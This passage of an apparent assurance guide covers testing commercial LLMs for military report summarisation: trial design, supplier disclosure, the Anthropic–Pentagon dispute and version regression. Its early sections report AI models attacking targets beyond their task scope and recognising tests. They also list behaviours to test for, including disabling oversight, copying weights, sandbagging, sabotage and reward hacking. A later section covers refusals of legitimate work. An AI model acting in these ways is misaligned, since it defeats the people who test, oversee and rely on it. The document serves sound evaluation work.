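| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
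| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack where attacking was easier. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, which is more reassuring. However, the newer Claude models also suspected that someone was testing their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

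GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent may instead be too high, since the model might have held back if it had believed the targets were real. Even so, its attacks went beyond what its task allowed.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out much of its awareness that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified alignment testing as at least part of the purpose in 45 per cent of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so neither figure is the true rate of awareness.

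### Low risk because of limited ability

If behavioural tests cannot settle the question, a supplier can argue instead that its model could not do great harm even if it tried. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or conduct that people did not intend. Ten months earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had judged a similar risk to be very low in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

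METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August judgement in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the judgement as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions.

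An argument from inability holds whether or not a model recognises tests, because a model that cannot carry out a long deception will not do so in service. But it requires showing where the model's abilities end, which gets harder as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit, although the results fitted the existing trend. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

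AISI's results suggest how quickly such an argument can fail. The share of runs with an attempted delivery was zero for GPT-5.5, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think the share may have risen partly because more capable models overcame practical obstacles. A ministry that accepts a model because it cannot do something should therefore record what the model cannot do, and test every successor for it. METR's judgement also concerns catastrophes, so it is not evidence of how often a summariser leaves out a load limit.

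### What Apollo Research advises defence agencies to test

Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, advise American defence and intelligence agencies to test for misaligned conduct directly. They work at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming, meaning the pursuit of misaligned goals while hiding true objectives or capabilities. They know of no test that can guarantee a model will behave as intended. They propose something closer to a background check, in which evaluators look for signs that it will not. At a minimum, agencies should test whether a model:

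- tries to disable the means of overseeing it
- tries to copy its own weights elsewhere
- deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging
- sabotages a task or system
- reports information to others without telling its user
- games the measure of its success (reward hacking)
- covertly uses a tool it has no permission to use
- deliberately misstates facts, including facts about its own actions.

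Before testing begins, agencies should set out the results they expect. They should start in a controlled environment, then repeat the tests in realistic conditions, beginning with low stakes and unclassified material.

The brigade does not need every test for every system. A summariser without tools cannot copy its weights or contact outsiders, but it could still underperform, sabotage the summary or misstate a report. The agent that questions battalions needs most of the tests. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in agencies wanting them. The advice is still sensible, provided nobody treats a pass as proof, since a model may pass a test only because it recognises that it is being tested.

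### The case for scepticism

Sceptics think that contrived scenarios and dramatic language make these models sound more dangerous than they are. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. UK AISI gives the sceptics stronger support, since it accepts that its own set-up partly enabled the July attacks. It tested the models in a configuration that is not available to the public. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

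The replays are even more contrived. They start from a run in which Mythos 5 was already about to attack, so the 25 attacks in 25 replays do not show how often an ordinary run would reach that point. All the experiments also concern hacking, so Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of task.

These are good reasons not to use the rates as forecasts. The brigade cannot infer from Mythos 5's 60 per cent that its agent will deceive a battalion six times in ten, or even once in a thousand. But the July maintainer was a real person, and some of the agents that exceeded their task had the instructions they needed to complete it properly. A wartime headquarters can also resemble the contrived scenario more than an office does, when tasks are hard, instructions are incomplete and the supplier has perhaps switched off some filters at the ministry's request.

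### Making a test closer to service

The brigade's testers can start by making the agent's tasks realistic, using archived reports, the prompt and software that will go into service, and simulated battalions that answer late, in half-sentences or not at all. They can then check the realism by giving the model 50 test tasks and 50 real ones, each in a separate session, and asking each time whether the task is a test. Guessing would get about 50 of the 100 right. If the model gets 80 right, the testers should find out what distinguishes the test tasks from the real ones.

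Testers should also report the share of runs in which the model mentions being tested, and give the results for those runs separately. Suppose the model breaks a rule in 6 of 300 runs, or 2 per cent. It mentions a test in 200 runs and breaks no rule in any of them, so all 6 violations fall in the other 100. If the model rarely mentions tests in service, 6 per cent is the safer estimate of how often it will break a rule there, with a range of about 2 to 13 per cent. Even that could be too low, because the model may have detected the test in some of those 100 runs without mentioning it.

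Once the agent enters limited service, the testers can compare its records with those from the trial. Suppose it asked the battalion before changing a grid reference in 96 per cent of 200 relevant test runs, but in only 84 per cent of 200 relevant runs in service. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. To find the cause, the testers can rerun the service reports in the test environment, with the same software and starting memory. If the agent again asks about 84 per cent of the time, the reports probably explain the drop. If it returns to 96 per cent, something about the test environment is changing its behaviour, and the trial overstated how often it would ask in service.

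## What can be known about a model that someone else built?

The brigade can use its own records to compare how its agent behaves in trials and in service. Only the supplier could tell it what data the LLM was trained on, which faults the supplier already knows about, and what changed between versions. If the supplier refuses, the brigade has to decide how far to rely on the model without this information.

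### What an assurer wants and what suppliers give

Most commercial LLMs are closed, meaning the supplier does not release the weights. Five kinds of information about a closed model would help the brigade's testers.

| Information | What the brigade could do with it | What a closed supplier typically gives |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Check whether its test reports were included, and who could have planted material | A general description of the sources |
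| Known weaknesses | Test those first | The weaknesses it chooses to publish, seldom about field reports |
| Test records | See which cases failed, and recalculate the error rates | Summary scores |
| Safeguards | Predict which reports the model or a filter will refuse | A usage policy and an outline of the filters |
| Change history | Decide which tests to repeat | Version names and release notes |

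Some suppliers publish a good deal about their models. Anthropic's system cards report security tests, and its risk report lists the company's doubts about its own methods. But these documents address all of a model's users, and readers have to take most of the results on trust.

Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, examined why suppliers withhold information. They work with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia. One source called the origin of training data the "biggest issue" with bought-in AI. Suppliers are not fully open about where their data comes from because they worry about copyright and intellectual property. They also lack specific guidance on what government customers require, so some information may be missing because nobody has asked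 for it precisely.

### What the British directive asks of suppliers

The UK Ministry of Defence wants to be as confident in the AI it buys as in the AI it builds. It accepts that this is harder than with ordinary software, and that its teams may have to set up extra assurance work to make up for missing evidence.

A closed commercial model can meet several of the directive's supplier clauses. Suppliers must show that they have the people, processes and experience for the job, which a large AI company can do. When the AI comes from abroad, a senior officer responsible for AI must be satisfied that it meets British ethical policy, and someone must provide a statement of ethics assurance. The officer can make that judgement on partial evidence, though the judgement will be weaker.

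Before a team reuses an existing model, the risk owner must have "appropriate access" to information about its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and operational design domain. "Appropriate" is open to interpretation. A published system card might be enough for a tool that drafts travel requests, but it contains no information about load limits on bridges. No supplier can state the operational design domain of a general LLM in the sense used in the directive, so the brigade has to declare its own. The contractor must also give compelling reasons why the commercial components have not undermined confidence in the summariser. The brigade's own trials could supply much of that argument.

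A closed model fails the provenance clause. The ministry requires teams to assure and document the origin of all training and testing data, including third-party data, and to keep that record from collection onwards. One purpose is to exclude material planted by an adversary. The supplier of a closed LLM does not hand over such a record, and probably could not compile a complete one for text from the public web. Teams must also keep all data that influences the output under configuration control. The brigade can do this for its prompt and its list of place names, but not for the pretraining text.

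Both requirements are compulsory, so a British team that builds a summariser on a closed LLM has to tailor the directive and record the risk it is accepting. The ministry also says that the gaps in assurance will be too great in some applications, and that teams must not adopt AI there.

A further clause, which is only recommended, would address access to data and algorithms as well as the finished model, and would settle who owns each of them and the tests. The brigade is unlikely to get the supplier's data, but it can insist on owning the tests, which it will need if it ever has to compare this LLM with a replacement.

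### System cards and contract terms

Powell and Oswald propose that the supplier and customer fill in a system card together. Anthropic uses the same term for a public document about a model in general, but the CETaS card covers one system in one use. Its template has sections on the mission and legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and the points that need updating over time. The completed card serves as the assurance case.

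For the summariser, the supply-chain section would name the LLM's supplier, the company that hosts it, the contractor and whoever wrote the example summaries. The entry for the origin of the pretraining data might read "not disclosed", which is still useful because the commander can see what she is being asked to accept.

A full card can also be wrong, and most of its entries would come from a supplier that wants to make the sale. Powell and Oswald therefore add guidance on what counts as good evidence, training for its reviewers, and contract clauses that oblige suppliers to disclose more. They illustrate the framework with hypothetical cases and call for trials on real ones. By November 2024 the Ministry of Defence had given its teams a template model card and sets of assurance questions as preliminary guidance, which it planned to test on live projects.

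A contract could oblige the supplier to report known weaknesses, give notice of changes and keep an old version running for a year. Whether a supplier agrees depends on bargaining power, and Powell and Oswald note that suppliers often have a lot of it. Sometimes a single company is the only source of the most advanced systems. A ministry buying for all its forces has more bargaining power than a contractor working for a single brigade. But even the Pentagon, which has the largest defence budget, was in tension with AI developers in late 2025 over intellectual property and the permitted uses of AI systems, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). No contract can make a supplier disclose what it does not know, such as whether someone has secretly planted a backdoor.

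### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can sometimes see things that a customer cannot. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

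OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

This should produce better evidence than METR's October review, which relied on a report that Anthropic had written. It helps the brigade only indirectly, because these evaluators look for dangerous behaviour rather than omitted load limits, and they may never see a version made for classified work. A ministry could ask suppliers to give access to an evaluator with a security clearance and a list of military questions, but that would again depend on the supplier's consent.

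### Refusals as a kind of unreliability

A model fails when it refuses a legitimate task, whatever the reason. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which presumably has to ask about diseases in ways that would look suspicious from a member of the public. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to resolve the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

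Refusals are likely to cluster around certain subjects, so a low average can hide a high refusal rate on one of them. Suppose one set of reports in 50 mentions a chemical weapon, and the LLM refuses to summarise half of those sets and no others. The refusal rate is 1 per cent overall but 50 per cent when chemical weapons appear. A random trial of 300 sets would contain only about six such cases, so the testers should write extra ones, as with the hospital reports, and also write extra cases for explosives, prisoners and casualties.

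An outright refusal does limited harm, because the duty officer sees a blank page and writes the summary herself. A line that goes missing without notice is worse, as happened when a content filter cut briefs short in Scale AI's planning test. Ordinary software can check that every report number appears either in the summary or in a list of reports left out.

Testers also need to know where a refusal comes from. The court order describes three layers of protection in commercial Claude: training, safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, the second layer only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block or change an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

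If training causes a refusal, testers can find it before deployment, and it will remain in that version of the model. A supplier that runs a filter can change it without changing the model, so earlier test results may no longer apply. A usage policy cannot block an answer. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was purely contractual, and the company could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude. A customer that breaks such a policy risks losing access to the model, but the breach does not make the software stop in the middle of a task.

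### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with Anthropic's usage policy. Relations had been good until then. Anthropic had obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

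That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the company based the limits on knowledge of how the models behave and was not second-guessing military operations. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

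The department held that the government decides how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no say. In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said no supplier would hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to telephone for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, any commander would have good reason to object.

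Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February, threatening to label the company a supply-chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude under a law for goods essential to national security. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

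In his memorandum supporting the label, Michael gave technical reasons as well as contractual ones. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war, that the model might "drift", and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Two days after the memorandum's date, he wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. It also did not rebut the evidence that a new version is a separate model,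 which the cloud companies and the department test before anyone approves it for operations. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

The appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the other law, took the opposite view. In April it declined to suspend the label during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part. On 25 September the court upheld the label 2–1, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas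 wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in November, without a settlement, and the Pentagon had by then replaced Claude.

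For an assurer, the fear of a sudden shutdown combines several risks. The evidence in California rules out a remote switch-off of a deployed model. Claude or any other LLM could still refuse a request at a bad moment because of its training, and testers can estimate how often this happens. The supplier can also decline to provide the next version, which is a matter for the contract.

Michael's worry about backdoors has more technical merit than the court record suggests. Lin observed that the government had not explained why testing before deployment would fail to find hidden biases. Such tests can miss a backdoor, but that is true of every supplier's model, including the ones that replaced Claude.

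Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons also gave the department a useful supplier's statement of a known weakness, which the British directive instructs risk owners to obtain. The department could have treated the statement as a warning and tested the claim, without conceding that a company should make the decision. The limit on surveillance was mainly about rights, so no test could have settled it.

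Other suppliers accepted looser terms. Lawfare, an American publication on national-security law, reports that xAI agreed to no restrictions on Grok. OpenAI announced limits resembling Anthropic's, but its published contract restricts autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control, and Hegseth can rewrite the department's policy. Looser terms make a dispute over use less likely, but they are not evidence that a model is reliable enough for the uses they permit.

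### Two models withdrawn

A supplier can also lose the right to provide a model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October, dates the order to 12 June and says the models returned on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* dates the order to 21 June and calls the action rushed, opaque and legally dubious.

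*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post sympathetic to Anthropic, says that a jailbreak triggered the order and that other leading models had the same weakness. It also says that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which forced the company to suspend its own access as well as the public's.

Going by the earlier date, the models were unavailable for 19 days, and the brigade would have had to produce 38 summaries without them. One such interruption a year would make the summariser unavailable about 5 per cent of the time. An outage is less dangerous than an error in a summary because everyone notices it, but staff who have stopped practising the manual method may do it badly.

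A British brigade has a particular reason to plan for this, because it is a foreign user under American export controls. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends that teams assess foreign export controls on models, data and algorithms, so that the ministry stays free to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate its AI. A contract offers little protection, because the supplier must still obey its own government. The brigade would do better to keep a second LLM that comes from a supplier in another country and has already passed the acceptance test.

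### Closed, open-weight and defence-built models

How much a tester can see and control depends partly on who trained the model and partly on where it runs.

| | Closed, on the supplier's service | Closed, on the customer's systems | Open-weight, on the customer's systems | Trained from scratch for defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hidden | Hidden | Usually hidden | The ministry can keep full records |
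| Weights | Hidden | Usually hidden | Open to inspection and change | Open to inspection and change |
| Version | The supplier can replace it | Fixed until the customer installs another | Fixed until the customer changes it | Fixed until the ministry changes it |
| Refusals and filters | The supplier sets them | Training sets the refusals, and the customer can negotiate the filters | The customer can change both | The ministry sets both |
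| Withdrawal | The supplier can cut off access | A contract or a law can end its use | The copy remains, though a law could forbid its use | The ministry decides |

For the summariser, where the model runs probably matters more than whether its weights are public. A fixed copy on the brigade's own systems protects the brigade from unannounced changes and sudden loss of access, even if the weights are not public.

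Open weights also let testers run the model as often as they like, study its internal workings and measure what fine-tuning changed. If the model refuses to summarise reports of chemical weapons, the contractor can train the refusal away, although that creates a new model to test. But nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at its billions of weights, and without the training data an open-weight model fails the provenance clause, as a closed one does. The ministry also has to supply any filters itself.

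A "defence model" is often an adapted commercial model, such as Claude Gov or the Pentagon's planned regional models. The customer may have good records of the adaptation but none of the pretraining. Only a model trained from scratch could meet the provenance clause in full. Training from scratch is realistic for the vehicle classifier, but few ministries could collect and document enough text for a capable LLM. Under the British directive, a model developed on classified data must carry at least the same classification as the data, so fewer outsiders could check a model that a ministry trained on secret reports.

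### The Senate's proposed reporting rules

In October 2026, US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, put forward a bill that would require some disclosure from suppliers. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions, and would give the secretary 180 days to issue the regulations.

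Suppliers would have to report their security practices, who has access to the weights, any theft or sabotage, and any cases where a model evaded its safeguards or acted unprompted. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour.

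The Pentagon would learn far more about known weaknesses and incidents than a system card usually contains. But the seven days start only when the supplier discovers that a problem is material, which leaves the supplier much discretion. A company with millions of civilian users might not consider a flaw that makes the LLM drop warnings material. The threshold would exclude many smaller contractors, probably including one that builds a summariser for a single brigade. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so an allied ministry using the same model would see them only if the Americans shared them.

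The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on 8 October. Congress was also considering changing the law behind the supply-chain label. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War summary judgment* (2026), a forum post about the July hearing in California, the next defence spending bill would forbid the Pentagon to label an American company a supply-chain risk because it declined contract terms.

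## How long do test results stay valid?

Suppose the summariser passes its acceptance test in March and the brigade takes it on operations. By September the contractor has rewritten the prompt twice, the list of place names covers a different country, and half the duty officers are new. The March result still holds for the system the testers examined, which the brigade no longer uses.

### What can change after a test

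Software teams use version control, a program that stores every version of a file and records who changed it and when. Version control would capture only some of the changes that matter for the summariser.

| What changes | Example | Does ordinary version control record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The contractor installs a newer LLM | Yes, unless the supplier changes the model without changing its name |
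| Prompt and settings | The contractor asks for shorter lines | Yes, if the contractor keeps them in files |
| Retrieved documents | The staff update the list of place names every morning | Only if someone saves each day's copy |
| Tools | A map service corrects its roads | It records the connection to the service, but not changes inside it |
| Safeguards | The supplier tightens a filter | No, if the supplier runs the filter |
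| Users | A new duty officer checks fewer lines | No |
| The enemy | An attacker finds a new way to hide instructions | No |

The last two can invalidate a result even if every file stays the same, as can an agent's memory.

A supplier can also change what runs behind a version name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, estimated how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a single letter to 189 hosted LLMs and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers counted only unusually large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 models hosted by OpenAI. The method cannot show whether answers got worse, or whether a company changed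 the model itself or only the hardware and software running it. Two hosting companies declined to share details, and two others did not reply.

### A product that got worse around an unchanged model

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a tool for programmers, had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

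- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a measure to delete the model's old reasoning once, after an idle hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep most final answers under 100 words. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later included one with a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

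Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback or reproduce the faults in its own tests. A customer who recorded only the model's version would have seen no change in that record during the faulty periods. The brigade's contractor could easily make a similar mistake, since an instruction to write shorter lines might be enough to remove "but not tanks".

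Changes to a model or the software that runs it can also make its answers worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* reports that in August 2025 an upgrade to Anthropic's serving software degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, long enough for the brigade to have produced four or five summaries.

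### The pressure to update quickly

In its January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, which also required "any lawful use" clauses, the Department of War (2026) directs CDAO to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that enables "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". It makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The target covers how quickly the department must be able to deploy a model, and does not order every unit to switch within 30 days or exempt new models from testing. But the memorandum lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

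Actual deployment has been slower. Work on the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it in early July, but Tucker reports that it arrived on 31 August. This first installation included building a secure environment, so later versions should arrive sooner. It was still much faster than Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 to its top-secret government cloud, a more demanding setting, which took 18 months according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

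The argument for replacing models quickly is that keeping an old one can also do harm. Suppose a new LLM would reduce the brigade's rate of material errors from 5 to 3 per cent. With 60 summaries a month, each month of delay would lead to about one error that the new LLM would have avoided. Newer models may also resist attacks better, and an enemy has less time to study a model that is soon replaced. An official told Vincent that the department wants to deploy capabilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt". The memorandum goes further, asserting without evidence that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

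The argument against the 30-day target is that it leaves too little time to learn much from real use. Even if all 60 of the brigade's summaries in that period were free of material errors, the brigade could conclude only that the error rate was below about 5 per cent, by the 3/n rule. Archived reports provide more cases, but officers still have to mark the results. Duty officers also learn where a particular model tends to go wrong, and some of that knowledge becomes useless after an update. The target is reasonable for travel forms, where errors do little harm, but the memorandum makes no exception for intelligence or targeting.

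The Pentagon has cut staff at the office that oversees operational testing, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025). He argued that the office did redundant work that slowed the fielding of weapons. He also claimed that the changes would save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk. Former senior defence officials interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cut might speed up fielding but feared the loss of independent oversight.

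A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and some had to assess unfamiliar kinds of weapon. Authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 and had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO. The office's list of programmes shrank from 265 to 173, for several reasons. The office oversees weapon programmes, so the cuts may not affect a chatbot for paperwork. But frequent model updates in a weapon programme would create more work for independent testers when the Pentagon has fewer of them.

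### Comparing two versions on the same reports

Testers repeat a regression test after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. Suppose the brigade's contractor proposes a new LLM. The testers take 1,000 reports from the archive, have both the old and new LLMs summarise each report in one line, and mark the summaries against the same notes. The old LLM gets 950 right, and the new one 970.

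| | New LLM right | New LLM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old LLM right | 920 | 30 |
| Old LLM wrong | 50 | 0 |

The 920 reports that both got right do not help to show which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 80 on which they differ, the 50 that the new LLM fixed and the 30 that it broke:

(50 − 30)² ÷ (50 + 30) = 400 ÷ 80 = 5.0.

If the new LLM were as likely to break a report as to fix one, a value of 5.0 or more would occur only about 2.5 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.025). The new LLM is therefore probably better on average for reports like these.

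Somebody still has to read each of the 30 new failures. The new LLM makes all of its errors on reports that the old one got right, so duty officers may not be watching for them. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 reports contain a load limit. The old LLM got all 40 right, but in 12 of the 30 new failures the new one left out the limit. Accuracy on load limits would have fallen from 100 to 70 per cent, even though overall accuracy has risen. The brigade could reject the update, or use ordinary software to copy the limits and then repeat the test.

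Real updates also fix some answers and break others. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3 on 2,000 exam-style questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put each question to both models ten times and found that answers had reliably improved on 11.0 per cent of the questions and reliably got worse on 10.3 per cent. Among the questions where change could be measured, more got worse than improved in physics, while the reverse was true in law, economics and psychology. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which had models judge search results, found that Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7 per cent of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. In the brigade's example, the equivalent loss is 3.2 per cent (30 ÷ 950). Larger models may be steadier, but the brigade can't assume so.

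Some of the 30 failures may also be chance variation between runs. In single runs of the two Llama models, 329 questions appeared to change, but Cacioli found no reliable change in 83 of them over repeated runs. Single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. The testers should therefore run every report at least three times on each LLM, not just the 80 that changed. They can also compare runs of the old LLM with each other to see how many reports appear to "break" without an update.

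Testers would save a lot of work if they could predict which correct answers an update will turn into wrong ones. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried several signals on small open-weight models, including the new model's confidence and how far its output differed from the old model's. No signal was best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model, but this clearly raised overall accuracy in only one of the three examples they highlight. Using the old model also loses some answers that only the new model would have got right.

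The set of test reports also needs maintenance, because the contractor may gradually tune the prompt to it. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set and a fresh one. The brigade could take the fresh set from last month's reports, which would also show whether the reports have become harder. Neither set should consist only of reports the old LLM handled correctly, because such a set can reveal where an update makes results worse but not where it improves them.

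### Keeping the evidence up to date

Pinning a version means fixing the model, prompt and settings until the brigade decides to change them. This prevents unexpected updates, but the brigade keeps the old version's faults and misses security improvements. If the supplier retires that version, the brigade may have to accept several years of changes at once. On a supplier's service, the brigade must also trust the supplier to keep the pinned version unchanged. The hourly check that Chauvin and colleagues devised would cost about 14 cents a year per model at the prices they used, but only 23 per cent of the services they could reach returned the probabilities it needs.

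The brigade also needs a list of changes that trigger a retest. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests after any change of supplier, model version, prompt or retrieval method, and after major changes to the documents. The brigade could add to this list new tools, new filters, a move to another country and news of a new attack. Each trigger means more testing, so the size of the test should match the size of the change. A nightly automatic run on 50 planted facts might be enough for new place names, while a new LLM needs a test on the full 1,000 reports.

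In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest grouping the tests by risk, setting a threshold for each group and holding back any update that misses one. An update that lost 12 of 40 load limits would then fail, whatever its average score. But more thresholds mean more false alarms. If a harmless update has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of ten independent groups, it has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least one. The researchers admit that they set their own thresholds by intuition and that finding better methods is still an open problem.

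In staged fielding, the new version first runs in the background, where testers read its summaries while the commander still receives the old version's. Then one brigade uses it before the others. Anthropic promised similar trial periods and gradual releases after its problems with Claude Code. If ten brigades ran the new version in the background for a month, they would produce 600 summaries, enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. The armed force has to pay for two systems during that time, and two headquarters may receive different summaries of the same reports.

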